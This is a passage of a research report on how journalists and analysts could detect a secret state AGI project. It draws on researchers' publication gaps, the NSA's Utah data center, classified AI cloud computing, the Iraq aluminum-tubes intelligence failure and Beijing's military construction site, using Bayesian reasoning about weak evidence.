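| 6 or more | 0.2 groups | 6 groups | 9 groups |

Suppose also that there is a one in ten chance that a secret project recruited one such group that year. With nine innocent clusters of six or more, any particular cluster has about a 1% chance of belonging to the project. Waiting two years helps only a little. The chance that an active researcher publishes nothing falls to 0.25%, so clusters from pure chance practically vanish, but the researchers whom companies hired still aren't publishing.

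Nine clusters are few enough to check by hand, though. A reporter could look up the missing researchers' profiles, ask their former students about them and try to find out who hired them. Six colleagues with no traceable employer would be much better evidence of a secret project than six who had only stopped publishing. But the people running a careful project would expect these checks and give the researchers a plausible employer.

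### Why researchers stop publishing

Commercial secrecy is the most common innocent explanation when AI scientists stop publishing. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size, design and training compute, citing competition and safety. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) finds that the share of AI papers with industry funding has fallen by 14% since 2020. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) finds that, at five AI conferences, the share of empirical papers with at least one industry author has dropped notably since a peak between 2018 and 2021. Both shares could also have fallen because universities published more, but the declines are consistent with what companies say about their own caution.

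Researchers are also moving from universities to industry, which publishes less. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026) summarizes a 2025 study by Jurowetzki and colleagues of 143,000 AI researchers, which found a rising number of these moves. A start-up that hires half a laboratory produces the same cluster of gaps in publication records as a secret state project.

Politics can produce publication gaps that look even more suspicious. *Building a Wall Around Science* estimates that tension between the United States and China cut the output of ethnically Chinese researchers in the US by 8 to 11% and raised their rate of exit by 10%. Some of those who leave may reappear in China after a pause, as an analyst would also expect if Beijing had recruited them. Interrupted funding can cause gaps too. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (2024) finds that when American laboratories'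 grants were interrupted, 87% of the extra people pushed out of US jobs as a result were not publishing either.

Conference rules and boycotts can also create gaps in researchers' publication records. In March 2026, NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, announced that it would not review or publish papers from institutions under US sanctions, according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026). China had overtaken the United States in papers presented there the year before. An analyst who counted only NeurIPS papers could mistake excluded researchers, and anyone who boycotted the conference in protest, for recruits to a secret program. In 2018, more than 3,000 researchers pledged to boycott the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence* because it would charge readers. Counting papers from every journal, conference and preprint site removes most of this problem, since researchers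 who avoid one outlet usually publish in another.

### Travel limits

In early 2025, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Officials reportedly feared that travelers might reveal confidential information, or that the US might detain an executive as a bargaining chip. *The Information* reported soon after that some DeepSeek employees could not travel abroad freely and had handed in their passports.

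These limits suggest that Beijing considers the knowledge of commercial AI staff sensitive. They are weak evidence of a secret project, because a government that only wanted to protect its successful companies would do the same. Outsiders also have trouble telling whether a researcher missed a foreign conference because of a travel ban or for another reason, such as a refused US visa. A change at one company would be more informative, for example if its limits suddenly expanded from a few senior researchers to hundreds of junior engineers while competitors' staff still traveled.

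### A team that was already silent

If a secret project hired 300 professors away from their universities, the departures would be easy to notice, but 300 engineers leaving secretive AI companies probably wouldn't be. If a country's leading AI companies employed 5,000 technical staff and 10% left each year, 500 people would change jobs anyway, more than the project needed. Many of the engineers would have published nothing for years, so joining the project would leave no new gap in their publication records.

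Chinese companies have been more open about their staff than American ones. DeepSeek's reports on its V3 and R1 models name the contributors and mark with an asterisk those who have since left. In 2025 Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution used publication records to trace the careers of more than 200 DeepSeek authors, and found that more than half had never studied or worked outside China. If a state project took 50 of these people, the next report might show 50 new asterisks. But the company could leave the names unmarked, or stop publishing the list and say it wanted to keep competitors from poaching its staff.

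A government could also give a secret task to a company's existing team without moving anyone. It would not need false identity cards, and the employees' friends would already be used to hearing nothing about their work.

Scher thinks that AI systems may come to do most AI research, which would leave fewer human specialists whose disappearance could be noticed. He considers AI research harder to detect than past weapons programs. He reports that around half of the algorithmic innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing power to develop than eight H100 chips provide. Testing ideas at full scale takes far more, so observers may be able to detect a project through its chips even when they can't through its staff.

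Recruiters still have to approach more people than they hire. If one in three accepted, a project that wanted 300 specialists would have to contact 900, and 600 of them would stay in their jobs knowing about an unusual offer. Two ASML employees in that position talked to Reuters. A cautious recruiter would describe an ordinary job and explain the real one only after the candidate signed, so those who refused could report the offer but not its purpose.

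## The NSA's Utah Data Center and today's classified AI computing in the United States

A secret American project could buy its chips domestically and hire engineers from secretive AI companies without causing a noticeable drop in published research. Outsiders would therefore have to rely more on budgets, buildings and insiders. A test case for all three is the large data center that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, built at Bluffdale, Utah, in the early 2010s. The NSA never hid the building but refused to say what the computers would do, and most of what the public knows about their purpose came from former employees.

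### Budget lines and building contracts

In May 2009 the NSA asked Congress to fund a data center whose computers would draw 30 MW, with enough wiring and plumbing to expand to 65 MW. An internet forum post, *NSA Military Construction, Utah Datacenter FY 2010 Budget Estimates*, reproduces part of the request, including a power density suited to high-performance computing. By July, according to the Associated Press's *NSA picks Utah for data center* (2009), reporters had used public records to find the 65 MW figure and the site, 200 acres of a Utah National Guard base called Camp Williams. A press report quoted in security expert Bruce Schneier's *NSA Building Massive Data Center in Utah* (2009) found smaller items in congressional records, such as $6.8 million for a perimeter fence.

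The NSA's construction request was easy to spot in the Department of Defense's *FY 2010 Base Budget Estimates*, where it made up $1.04 billion of the $3.1 billion requested for construction by defense agencies, or about a third.

The government announced the center in October 2009 at the Utah state capitol, with the governor and both senators present. It was to be the hub of the Comprehensive National Cybersecurity Initiative, a largely classified program to defend government networks. LinuxSecurity noted that the center might also have other purposes.

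The Army Corps of Engineers, which managed construction, had to describe the project to bidders. Its website for contractors listed 100,000 square feet for computers, 900,000 for offices and technical support, and a chiller plant, as Data Center Knowledge reported that month. The Corps also specified that the center would be a Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility (SCIF), a space that meets strict security standards for handling intelligence. In September 2010 it awarded a $1.2 billion contract to three construction companies, according to Nextgov's *Army awards $1.2 billion contract for NSA data center in Utah* (2010). By then the center's location, cost, builders, floor area and planned power were public.

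### What the computers were for

In March 2012, drivers on the main highway south of Salt Lake City could see the complex, but the NSA was still not explaining it (Fidel (2012), in *National Security Agency not vouching for details about its Utah spy center*). That month James Bamford, the author of several books about the agency, published an article in *Wired* linking the center to Stellar Wind, a secret surveillance program. He said the NSA was sifting through billions of emails and phone calls inside and outside the United States, according to Democracy Now!'s *Exposed*. His best-known source was William Binney, a former NSA technical director. The NSA's director, Keith Alexander, denied the allegations but told KSL, a Salt Lake City broadcaster, that it would be ridiculous to say what the agency was doing in Utah because that would help its adversaries.

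Bamford also described a less conspicuous site at the national laboratory in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. By his account, scientists openly used one government supercomputer there while the NSA secretly worked on another for codebreaking, in a $41 million building on the same campus. The public supercomputer provided an ordinary explanation for the arrival of specialists and hardware, much as vaccine work did for Biopreparat.

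In June 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave reporters documents on the agency's collection of Americans' phone records and of data held by nine internet companies. The documents made Bamford's account of the center's purpose more believable, but they did not show which data the NSA stored in Utah, and the agency has never published that.

Insiders were less reliable on capacity. Binney told NPR that the center could hold five zettabytes (5,000 exabytes), enough for about 100 years of the world's communications. Specialists who read unclassified blueprints for *Forbes* estimated 3 to 12 exabytes, so Binney's figure was roughly 400 to 1,700 times higher. The blueprint estimate seems better, because 100,000 square feet of floor limits the number of storage racks. Binney knew what sort of data the NSA had wanted to collect, but he had left the agency in 2001, years before anyone designed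 the building.

### Electrical failures and water bills

The center looked almost finished from the highway in 2013, but its electrical system kept failing, which a satellite photograph would not have shown. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that October that ten failures in 13 months had destroyed equipment and delayed the opening by a year, based on project documents and on current and former officials (Benton's *Meltdowns Hobble NSA Data Center*). An NSA spokeswoman had said in September that the facility was ready for the agency to start installing machines, according to KCUR (2013). The tenth failure came two days after KCUR published her statement on September 23, by the dates in GCN (2013).

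Nate Carlisle, a reporter at *The Salt Lake Tribune*, asked the city of Bluffdale how much water it sold to the Utah Data Center. The city refused to say, at the NSA's urging. In a letter quoted by Daily Kos, the agency argued that "by computing the water usage rate, one could ultimately determine the computing power" of the center. In March 2014 a state records committee unanimously ordered the city to release the records. One member said that the water belonged to the public, according to DatacenterDynamics.

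The NSA's argument was sound in principle. Evaporating a gallon of water carries off about 9.3 megajoules of heat, so for a center that cools itself by evaporation:

heat removed in MW = gallons evaporated per day × 9.3 / 86,400

The Army Corps had predicted that the center would use a million gallons of water a day, which could remove about 108 MW of heat. That is a reasonable allowance for 65 MW of computers, the losses around them and the water that cooling towers drain to flush out salt. Actual use was much lower. The center used 6.2 million gallons in July 2013, its busiest month, and 2.8 million in February 2014, according to Associated Press (2014). Those amounts could have removed about 22 MW and 11 MW of heat.

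Bamford concluded from the records that the center was probably not fully running, and he was probably right. The July peak came two months before the NSA was ready to install its machines, so that water almost certainly did not cool working servers. Crews may have been testing the cooling plant or filling tanks. Cold air can do part of the cooling in winter, so the February figure could understate the load. The city's bills would have been even less useful, because the NSA paid a contractual minimum of about $30,000 a month no matter how little water it used.

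Bluffdale then dropped the state committee from its appeals process. The city attorney said the change was unrelated to the *Tribune*'s request, according to the Associated Press' *Bluffdale to no longer defer to Utah records panel*. After the change, a reporter whose request the city refused would have to appeal to the city council and then go to court.

The table sorts the main disclosures by the secret they exposed.

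| Date | What the public learned | Where it came from | Secret exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| May to July 2009 | Site, cost and planned power | Budget records | Existence |
| October 2009 | A role in cybersecurity | Official announcement | Purpose, as the government described it |
| September 2010 | Builders and floor areas | Contract award | Existence, in more detail |
| March 2012 | A link to domestic surveillance | Former officials, through Bamford | Purpose |
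| June 2013 | The NSA's collection programs | Snowden's documents | Purpose, indirectly |
| October 2013 | Ten electrical failures | Project documents and officials | Progress |
| March 2014 | Monthly water use | Public records request | Progress, roughly |

Public records revealed the existence of the NSA's Utah Data Center within weeks of the budget request. Without information from insiders, the public could learn little from them about its purpose beyond the government's own account.

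### Classified AI computing now

If the NSA refitted the Utah center with Blackwell chips like those in OpenAI's Abilene data center, 65 MW would support the equivalent of about 80,000 H100s. The agency would have to install liquid cooling for the racks, but the center would look the same from the highway.

The government increasingly gets classified computing from commercial companies. On July 30, 2026, CoreWeave, a company that rents AI chips to leading laboratories, announced that it would run its cloud inside SCIF-accredited data centers for US intelligence and defense agencies. The contractor Leidos will handle security accreditation, according to *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* (Constantin, 2026). Amazon has run a top-secret cloud for intelligence agencies since 2014. In November 2025, it said it would add nearly 1.3 GW of computing for government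 customers, some of it at lower levels of classification. The full addition would use ten times the power of a site with 100,000 H100s.

These announcements show that classified AI computing exists and who its customers are. They also make new secret work harder to notice. When few companies did classified computing, an AI company that built a SCIF would have stood out. Now it could be building one to run a chatbot for intelligence analysts.

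Even a hostile state with its own spies may be unable to tell which data centers do military work. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones hit three Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) reports that, according to Iranian state media, the aim was to investigate whether the facilities hosted American military and intelligence activities. That explanation may have been propaganda, but if it was sincere, Iran attacked without knowing whether they did.

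### Private data centers on federal land

The government is also inviting companies to build AI data centers on federal land, and it publishes the notices because it needs bidders. In April 2025 the Department of Energy listed 16 possible sites, and in July it chose four: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. All four have a history of nuclear work and experience restricting access. The Air Force offered land on five bases that October, and the Army followed with its own request for proposals.

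Outsiders would have less budget information about a project on such land than they had about the Utah center. The NSA needed an appropriation from Congress, so it had to describe the building in a budget. A company that leases federal land and pays for its own data center needs no construction appropriation. Its lenders and utility would see the plans but would not have to publish them. The base might be closed to drones and to reporters with cameras, but outsiders would still have satellite images, some air permits and the lease notice.

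Those traces would show that a data center exists on the base, which the government would already have announced. An observer could not assume that a data center beside a nuclear laboratory was doing secret work, because the departments say they choose such sites partly for their available land and power lines. If a classified tenant later replaced a commercial one, there might be no new notice.

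### Secret money in public totals

Some secret projects appear in public budgets as a sum without a description. A table in the National Security Agency's *Overseas Contingency Operations* (2010) requests $41.9 million for "Classified Project" at "Classified Location". The agency's requests for named projects can be much larger. Its *FY 2026 Military Construction, Defense-Wide* (2025) requests $981.6 million for three projects in Maryland and Texas.

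Most secret spending is less visible than that. By law, the government publishes one total for its national intelligence program each year, and the Pentagon publishes another for military intelligence. Together they came to $106.3 billion in 2024, up from $99.6 billion in 2023. The $3 billion needed for 100,000 AI chips would be less than 3% of the 2024 total and less than half of that year's increase. An outsider could not tell whether the increase went to satellites, salaries or AI. The public learned that the NSA received more than $10 billion in 2013 only because Snowden's documents included a breakdown by agency for that year.

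Budgets are therefore much more useful for finding a new government building than for finding a contract with a company that already has one.

### Taking over a company that already exists

A secret project would be hardest for outsiders to detect if the government signed a classified contract with a leading AI company, or took control of one, and the company used its existing staff and chips, because the government would add nothing they could see. The forecasters and policy specialists who estimated the odds of a US government-led project thought it far more likely to run through private companies than through a government laboratory.

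A government might need to take over only one building. Each of the eight buildings at Abilene has about 127,000 H100e, more than the 100,000 H100s used as a benchmark throughout this report. The building's electricity use and its entry on Epoch AI's map would stay the same after a takeover, and the chip orders would be months or years old, so the likelihood ratio for all these indicators would be about 1.

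El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, became the world's fastest publicly ranked supercomputer in November 2024 and switched to classified nuclear weapons work in 2025. The laboratory announced the switch. Without the announcement, outside scientists would still have noticed that they could no longer use the machine, but the building would have looked the same from outside.

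AT&T's San Francisco building is a precedent for a secret conversion. In 2003 it had a secret room where equipment copied internet traffic for the NSA, though from the street it still looked like an ordinary telephone building. Mark Klein, a technician there, noticed that only a colleague cleared by the NSA could enter the room. He later obtained wiring documents and went public in 2006, after retiring.

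An AI company doing secret work would probably change in similar small ways, but most of those changes have common explanations.

| Possible sign | Ordinary explanations | Strength as evidence of a secret AGI project |
|---|---|---|
| New access rules for a hall or a team | Trade secrets, or any classified customer | Weak, unless senior managers lose access too |
| Job advertisements that require security clearances | Routine government contracts | Very weak |
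| A company stops releasing its best models | Safety concerns, high running costs, poor results | Weak |
| Customers lose computing capacity | Shortages, breakdowns, a larger commercial customer | Weak |
| A large unnamed customer in company filings | Confidential commercial contracts | Weak to moderate, depending on the company's size |
| Background checks on hundreds of researchers at once | A large but ordinary defense contract | Moderate |

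Clearance requirements are a fairly good sign of classified work because, as the American Security Project points out, no federal rule requires security clearances or background checks for staff with access to AI data centers. If a commercial operator starts requiring top-secret clearances for its electricians, it almost certainly has a classified customer. That customer's work may not involve AI, though. The operator might be hosting an intelligence agency's email, for example.

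The vetting could reveal more than the advertisements. For a top-secret clearance, investigators usually interview the applicant's colleagues, neighbors and friends. If 500 researchers applied and investigators spoke to six people about each, up to 3,000 outsiders would know that somebody at an AI company needed a clearance. They would not know why, and each would know about only one or two applicants, so a reporter would have to hear from many of them to see that a whole research division was involved. The government could also spread the applications over a year or two, or begin with staff who already had clearances.

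A halted model release is ambiguous evidence of a secret project, even when the company gives a reason. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 for nine months because it feared misuse. A company with a secret government contract could truthfully give the same reason, since a model useful for cyberattacks would worry both its safety staff and the military. A loss of computing capacity for customers is just as hard to interpret. According to the American Security Project, about 60% of the data center capacity planned for 2027 was at a standstill in May 2026, so customers who could not get chips would have an obvious explanation.

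Company filings would be most likely to reveal a secret project if it rented computing from a small firm. Renting 100,000 H100s for a year at $2 an hour would cost about $1.75 billion, equal to about a third of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025. CoreWeave would have to tell investors that it had a customer of that size, though not necessarily name it. At Amazon, the same contract would be about a quarter of 1% of revenue and could go unnoticed. An agency acting on the president's authority can also exempt a company that cooperates with it on national security from some accounting rules. President George W. Bush delegated that authority to the director of national intelligence in 2006.

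Several weak signs together would be better evidence than one. Suppose an analyst thought there was a 1% chance that a company was working on a secret AGI project, then found five signs, each twice as likely if the company was working on one than if it was not. If the signs were independent, their combined likelihood ratio would be 32, which would raise the probability to about 24%. But they would not be independent, because a single ordinary defense contract could produce new access rules, clearance requirements, a large unnamed customer and a shortage of capacity for everyone else. Together, these signs would be good evidence of a contract but would hardly help the analyst judge whether its purpose was AGI.

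### How much security would give away

A government that took security seriously might make its project easier to find, because it might build a large new site. Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the security firm Gladstone AI spent a year studying how the United States could protect a national project to build superintelligence, and interviewed more than 100 specialists. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) calls for a new data center designed to be secure from the start, possibly with a gigawatt of power. They published a redacted version of the report and randomized the length of the blacked-out passages, presumably so that readers couldn't guess the missing words.

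The gigawatt site would be the easiest measure to notice, since satellites could see its cooling equipment. Harris and Harris warn that American data centers depend on Chinese parts, which China could use for spying or sabotage. A project that refused those parts would have to place unusual orders with other suppliers, whose sales staff might wonder why a customer would pay more and wait longer. Contractors would know about shielding meant to stop equipment from leaking information through radio signals. Better cybersecurity and efforts to disrupt foreign projects would leave almost nothing for the public to see.

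Harris and Harris's advice counts against the conversion scenario, because they argue that security "can't be bolted on later". An existing building might have Chinese components in its power and cooling systems, and hundreds of people would already know its layout. But they also expect the government to realize suddenly that it needs a project. Because a new data center takes so long to build, a government in a hurry would probably start in existing buildings and accept weaker security while it built a better site, which would make the project hardest to detect in its early months.

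Clearance rules might still expose a project in those early months. Harris and Harris say that a large share of researchers at leading American laboratories are Chinese nationals, which they consider a serious risk. Only US citizens can normally receive a security clearance, so a company that moved its best model into a classified program would have to exclude many of the people who built it. It could give them other work, but they would notice that colleagues had stopped discussing the next model with them. Some would resign and apply to competitors, where interviewers would ask why they had left.

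## Two misleading trails: Iraq's aluminum tubes and Beijing's military complex

Real clues can be misleading. In 2002 most American intelligence agencies concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons program, largely because it had tried to buy high-strength aluminum tubes, but the tubes were for artillery rockets. Since 2025 a huge building site in Beijing has prompted suspicion that it could conceal an AGI data center, which nobody has publicly confirmed or disproved.

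### Why the tubes looked nuclear

In 2000 Iraq's Military Industrialization Commission, which ran its arms factories, asked a Baghdad trader to buy 60,000 tubes at about $15 each. The order passed through a Jordanian company and an Australian one to a Chinese factory. According to David Albright's *Iraq’s Aluminum Tubes* (2003), about 2,000 tubes left Hong Kong in May 2001, and Jordan seized them. Each tube was 900 millimeters long and 81 millimeters across, with walls 3.3 millimeters thick, and was made of a very strong aluminum alloy called 7075-T6. UN sanctions barred Iraq from importing such tubes for any purpose without permission.

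The CIA thought Iraq's aluminum tubes were for rotors, the cylinders that spin uranium gas inside a centrifuge. One of its analysts, who had worked in the American centrifuge program, compared the tubes with two old designs that used aluminum rotors and found them similar. In November 2001 the Defense Intelligence Agency (2001) also judged the tubes' specifications consistent with Iraq's earlier rotors, but acknowledged that they might be rocket casings.

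After the 1991 Gulf War, analysts learned that Iraq's nuclear program was far larger than any intelligence agency had thought. The WMD Commission, a presidential inquiry, found in its 2005 *Case Study* that analysts later discounted the rocket explanation for the aluminum tubes partly because they did not want Iraq to fool them again.

### The case for rockets

IAEA inspectors recognized the dimensions. Iraq had declared 160,000 tubes of the same alloy, length, diameter and thickness, which it had bought in the 1980s to copy the Italian Medusa rocket. Many had corroded in outdoor storage. When Iraq restarted rocket production around 2000, it could salvage fewer than 20,000, so it needed more.

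| Feature | Why the CIA saw a centrifuge | Why it also suited a rocket |
|---|---|---|
| Alloy | Strong enough to spin very fast | The American Hydra 70 rocket uses the same one |
| Tight tolerances (small permitted errors in size) | Finer than American rockets require | Earlier rockets had missed their targets or stuck in the launcher |
| Protective coating | Could shield a rotor from damage | Iraq had lost tubes to corrosion |
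| Price | Up to $17.50 a tube, which seemed high | An American manufacturer quoted $19.27, without the tight tolerances |
| Quantity | Enough for a huge centrifuge plant | Iraq was making about 10,000 rockets a year |

The tubes' dimensions were the best evidence, because they matched the rocket exactly. A centrifuge builder would have had to cut each tube and probably shave its walls from 3.3 millimeters to about 1, which would have removed the coating and made the tight tolerances pointless. The CIA's estimate assumed 25,000 centrifuges, which would have needed 50,000 bearings and 50,000 end caps, and nobody detected Iraq buying them. The tube buyers had even advertised for a supplier on an aluminum industry website.

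The Army's experts on conventional weapons judged the tubes highly unlikely to be for rockets, which strengthened the CIA's confidence. But the Army's two main rocket analysts did not know the dimensions of Iraq's rocket. In September 2002 a CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Medusa, and the agency declined because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges.

### Who doubted it before the invasion

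On September 8, 2002, *The New York Times* reported the government's case, and National Security Advisor Condoleezza Rice said on CNN that the tubes were suited only to nuclear weapons programs. Two days later the BBC quoted Albright calling them "a weak indicator", according to a Washington Institute commentary. His institute then published its technical doubts. A September 22 press report archived by the Global Policy Forum (2002) said that Iraq had abandoned aluminum for steel and carbon fiber before the Gulf War ended its program.

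Albright did not claim that Iraq had no nuclear program. The title of his institute's October report, listed in the Institute for Science and International Security's *All Reports*, called the tubing an indicator of a centrifuge program but questioned whether it was specific to one. He also had help that most outsiders lack, because government scientists who disagreed with the CIA talked to him, some of them nervously, and he had worked with the IAEA's inspectors in the 1990s. Anyone who looked up the Hydra 70 could have seen that the alloy had other uses, but the exact match with Iraq's rocket was recorded in the inspectors' files.

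After returning to Iraq in late 2002, the inspectors examined design documents, purchase records and committee minutes. The Washington Post (2003) reported that by late January they were increasingly confident that the tubes were not for enriching uranium. On March 7, less than two weeks before the invasion, ElBaradei told the UN Security Council that the inspectors had found no evidence that the tubes were meant for anything but rockets.

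The Iraq Survey Group, which searched for weapons after the invasion, concluded that Iraq had not tried to revive its nuclear weapons program after 1991 and that the best explanation for the tubes was rocket production. It also found that just before the war Iraq was accepting lower-quality local tubes for the same rockets, which made its demand for such precise foreign tubes odd. The group blamed bureaucracy, saying that engineers under a demanding boss had tightened the specifications to look as if they were fixing the rockets' poor accuracy.

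### The building site in Beijing

At the end of January 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that China was building a wartime command center in southwest Beijing. According to AsiaNews (2025), satellite images showed about 1,500 acres of construction, begun in mid-2024, with deep holes that military experts thought would hold bunkers for China's leaders. About 100 cranes were at work. Straight Arrow News' *China building military base 10x larger than the Pentagon* relays that nearby hiking trails were closed, signs forbade drones and photographs, and a checkpoint blocked the back of the site, but no military presence was visible.

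Even the site's identification as a command center was an inference. The imagery analyst Renny Babiarz saw "several possible underground facilities" and said a full assessment needed more information, according to Taiwan News. A former US intelligence official thought the site's size and partly buried structures pointed to a replacement for the Cold War command center in the nearby Western Hills, according to Global Construction Review's *China building doomsday fortress 10 times bigger than Pentagon*.

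*Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* suggests that the complex might also, or even mainly, hide an AGI data center. Joe Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, published the post in his newsletter, the China-Russia Report. He argues that the site has plenty of room, that its military purpose would justify heavy security, and that underground halls would be hidden from satellites. The adjacent Qinglong Lake could supply cooling and partly mask the heat. He adds that a state training AGI would want one giant campus, because distance between sites slows communication between chips.

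Some of these premises are weaker than they look. The campus Meta planned in Richland Parish, Louisiana, covers about 2,250 acres. Webster calls the site far bigger than that campus, but bases the comparison on a figure of roughly 92 acres, which is the floor area of Meta's buildings (4 million square feet). The site is still easily big enough for a data center, but so are many other places in China.

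The lake would hide less than he hopes. If it covered one square kilometer and took all the heat from a 130 MW data center, it would absorb 130 watts per square meter. That would keep the water roughly 3 to 5 degrees Celsius warmer than normal, enough to show in thermal images and to leave open water when neighboring lakes freeze. The giant campus that Webster thinks a state would prefer could produce several times as much heat.

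Webster says that his brief, non-specialist search found no public evidence of large-scale AI computing at the site. He notes that a covert program would try to hide such evidence. This makes the empty search only weak evidence against his idea, but it doesn't make it evidence in favor.

### What would tell the two apart

A command center needs guards, deep foundations and tunnels, so seeing them at the site doesn't help distinguish Webster's explanation from the ordinary one, though other observations could.

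| Observation | Command center only | Large AI data center as well |
|---|---|---|
| Power supply | A modest substation and backup generators | New high-voltage lines and substations for 100 MW or more |
| Heat | Air vents and a few chillers | Rows of chillers or cooling towers, constant vapor in winter, or a warm lake |
| Deliveries | Blast doors, radios, office equipment | Thousands of racks of servers |
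| Staff | Officers, guards, communications troops | Hundreds of AI engineers |

Building underground hides the computers but not their heat, which has to leave through vents or water. Owners of underground data centers don't usually hide them. Tencent, for example, built one in tunnels inside a hill in Guizhou. Analysts can estimate the volume of a buried hall from the earth that trucks remove, but they can't tell from the earth whether the hall is a bunker or a data center.

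Heat is the most useful test, because a government can bury its power cables and put its substations indoors, but the site must still release its heat. Chip deliveries would be hard to spot. A cluster of 100,000 H100s comes to 12,500 eight-chip servers, or perhaps 3,000 racks. At 20 racks to a truck, that is about 150 truckloads, which would be easy to miss on a site with 100 cranes. Outsiders would be more likely to find the chips in purchase records.

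Finding 50 MW of cooling in Beijing would be good evidence of a military data center but only slight evidence of an AGI project, because militaries also need computers for other work. The NSA's center in Utah, for example, has room for 65 MW of computers and isn't suspected of being used to build AGI.

### Starting odds and the strength of a clue

The base rate of secret projects gives an analyst a starting probability, or prior. Bayes' rule then combines the prior with a clue's likelihood ratio:

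odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that a country has a secret AGI project, and that ten sites are equally likely to house it. Each site then has a prior probability of 2%, or odds of 2 to 98. If someone finds a clue at one of them that is ten times as likely to appear at a secret AGI site as elsewhere, the odds for that site rise to 20 to 98, or a probability of about 17%.

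The answer is so low because few such sites are secret AGI projects. Of 1,000 sites, 20 would be secret AGI projects and 980 would not. If the clue appears at half of the real projects and 5% of the other sites, it appears at 10 real projects and 49 other sites. The real projects are then 10 of the 59 sites with the clue, or 17%.

A prior of 2% is generous for Beijing. Governments have built many command bunkers, and none is known to have held a secret AGI data center. China also builds large AI clusters in the open. OODA Loop's *Stargate of China plan emerges to challenge US as AI superpower* describes one in Wuhu where 15 companies have built data centers, with a total investment of $37 billion. A secret state project could use a few halls there and avoid an excavation that foreign newspapers would photograph. The guards, tunnels and size of the Beijing site have likelihood ratios of about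 1, so they barely change the prior.

The CIA made a different mistake over the tubes. It asked whether they could be used in a centrifuge, and even the skeptics at the Department of Energy agreed that they could. But a likelihood ratio also requires estimating how probable the order was if Iraq wanted rockets. An Iraqi rocket program would almost certainly have ordered tubes of exactly that size, while a centrifuge program would have matched the rocket tubes' length, width and thickness only by an odd coincidence or on purpose.

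The CIA concluded that Iraq had deliberately made the tubes resemble rocket parts, and called the rockets a cover story. Jafar Dhia Jafar, who had run Iraq's enrichment program before 1991, later told investigators that such a cover would have been of little use because Iraq had trouble importing anything. The analysts also counted Iraq's record of deception twice, first to raise their starting probability and then to turn evidence for rockets into evidence for centrifuges. The WMD Commission concluded that for some analysts the cover-story theory had become impossible to disprove.

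### Two signs with one cause

If the analyst with the 2% prior found two independent clues, each ten times as likely at a secret AGI site as elsewhere, the combined likelihood ratio would be 100 and the probability would rise to 67%. A third such clue would raise it to 95%.

Now suppose that both clues have the same cause. Closed trails and a ban on drones, for example, both follow from a site being military, so an analyst who knows about the closed trails should already expect the drone ban. Say the ban has a 95% chance of appearing at a secret AGI site with closed trails, and an 80% chance at any other site with closed trails. The ban then has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2, and the probability that the site is a secret AGI site is about 20%. Treating the clues as independent would more than triple that probability.

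The prewar case on Iraq contained several such duplicates. The agencies' joint assessment of October 2002 counted Iraq's attempts to buy magnets as suspicious purchases and its planned magnet factory as activity at a suspicious site, though both belonged to one effort, which the sources themselves linked to Iraq's missiles. Three reports that Iraq was buying uranium from Niger came from one foreign intelligence service and rested on forged documents. Almost 100 reports on Iraq's supposed mobile germ laboratories came from one Iraqi engineer, code-named Curveball, who had made them up. The commission noted that daily briefings on the same subject seemed to confirm one another even when every report came from the same source.

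The Department of Energy was right about the tubes but still reached the wrong conclusion about Iraq's nuclear program. In a note of September 13, 2002, published by the National Security Archive, it said that the tubes were probably for conventional weapons, but that other indicators together showed a nuclear revival. Those indicators were mainly the magnets and similar equipment, the regrouping of former nuclear scientists, and later the Niger reports. The commission found that together they did not make a persuasive case.

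### How analysts protect themselves

The simplest protection is to trace each report to its origin and count all reports from the same origin as one. That sometimes means reading the original document. The IAEA saw at once that the Niger documents were forgeries, since one of them gave July 7 as a Wednesday in a year when it fell on a Friday. The CIA could have had copies months earlier and didn't look closely.

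Analysts can also decide in advance what would count against their theory. For Beijing, a sensible rule would be to drop most of the support for a large data center if the complex is finished and occupied and a winter of thermal images shows no unusual heat. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, recommended in 1999 that analysts list every plausible explanation and look for evidence that contradicts each one. If analysts had listed rockets as an explanation for Iraq's tubes, they would have needed the Medusa's specifications to test it.

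Combining weak records from different places can help if the records exist for different reasons. A customs entry in Malaysia, an application to a Chinese grid company and a thermal image of a roof come from unrelated people. If three such records pointed to one site, and each was three times as likely to appear if the site was secret, their combined likelihood ratio would be 27. That would raise the probability of a secret site from 2% to 36%, which would justify sending a reporter but not publishing an accusation.

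The same method can go badly wrong when software applies it to a whole country. Suppose a program checks 10,000 building sites for three signs, each of which appears at 5% of innocent sites. If the signs were independent, about one innocent site would show all three. But if 200 of the sites are ordinary military bases, which show all three signs because they are military, the program returns at least 200 false alarms. Each record in such a database needs a note explaining why it was included, and a person needs to read that note.

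### What a false accusation costs

The tubes were not the only reason for the invasion of Iraq, but senior officials made them central to the claim that Iraq was seeking nuclear weapons. The error had smaller consequences too. According to Albright, managers at the Chinese factory told the Australian supplier that Washington was prepared to use military force to stop the shipment. The Iraqi government threatened the Baghdad trader with jail for failing to deliver, and he fled the country. By March 2005 the CIA's analysts accepted that the tubes had most likely been for rockets, but the agency still had not published a correction.

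A false alarm can also make people dismiss the next warning too quickly, even though weak evidence for a program doesn't show that there is no program. In *North Korea's Alleged Large-Scale Enrichment Plant*, Albright (2007) criticized officials for again inferring a big centrifuge plant from aluminum tubes, but he accepted that questions about North Korea's centrifuges remained. In November 2010, North Korea showed visiting American scientists a hall that it said held 2,000 centrifuges.

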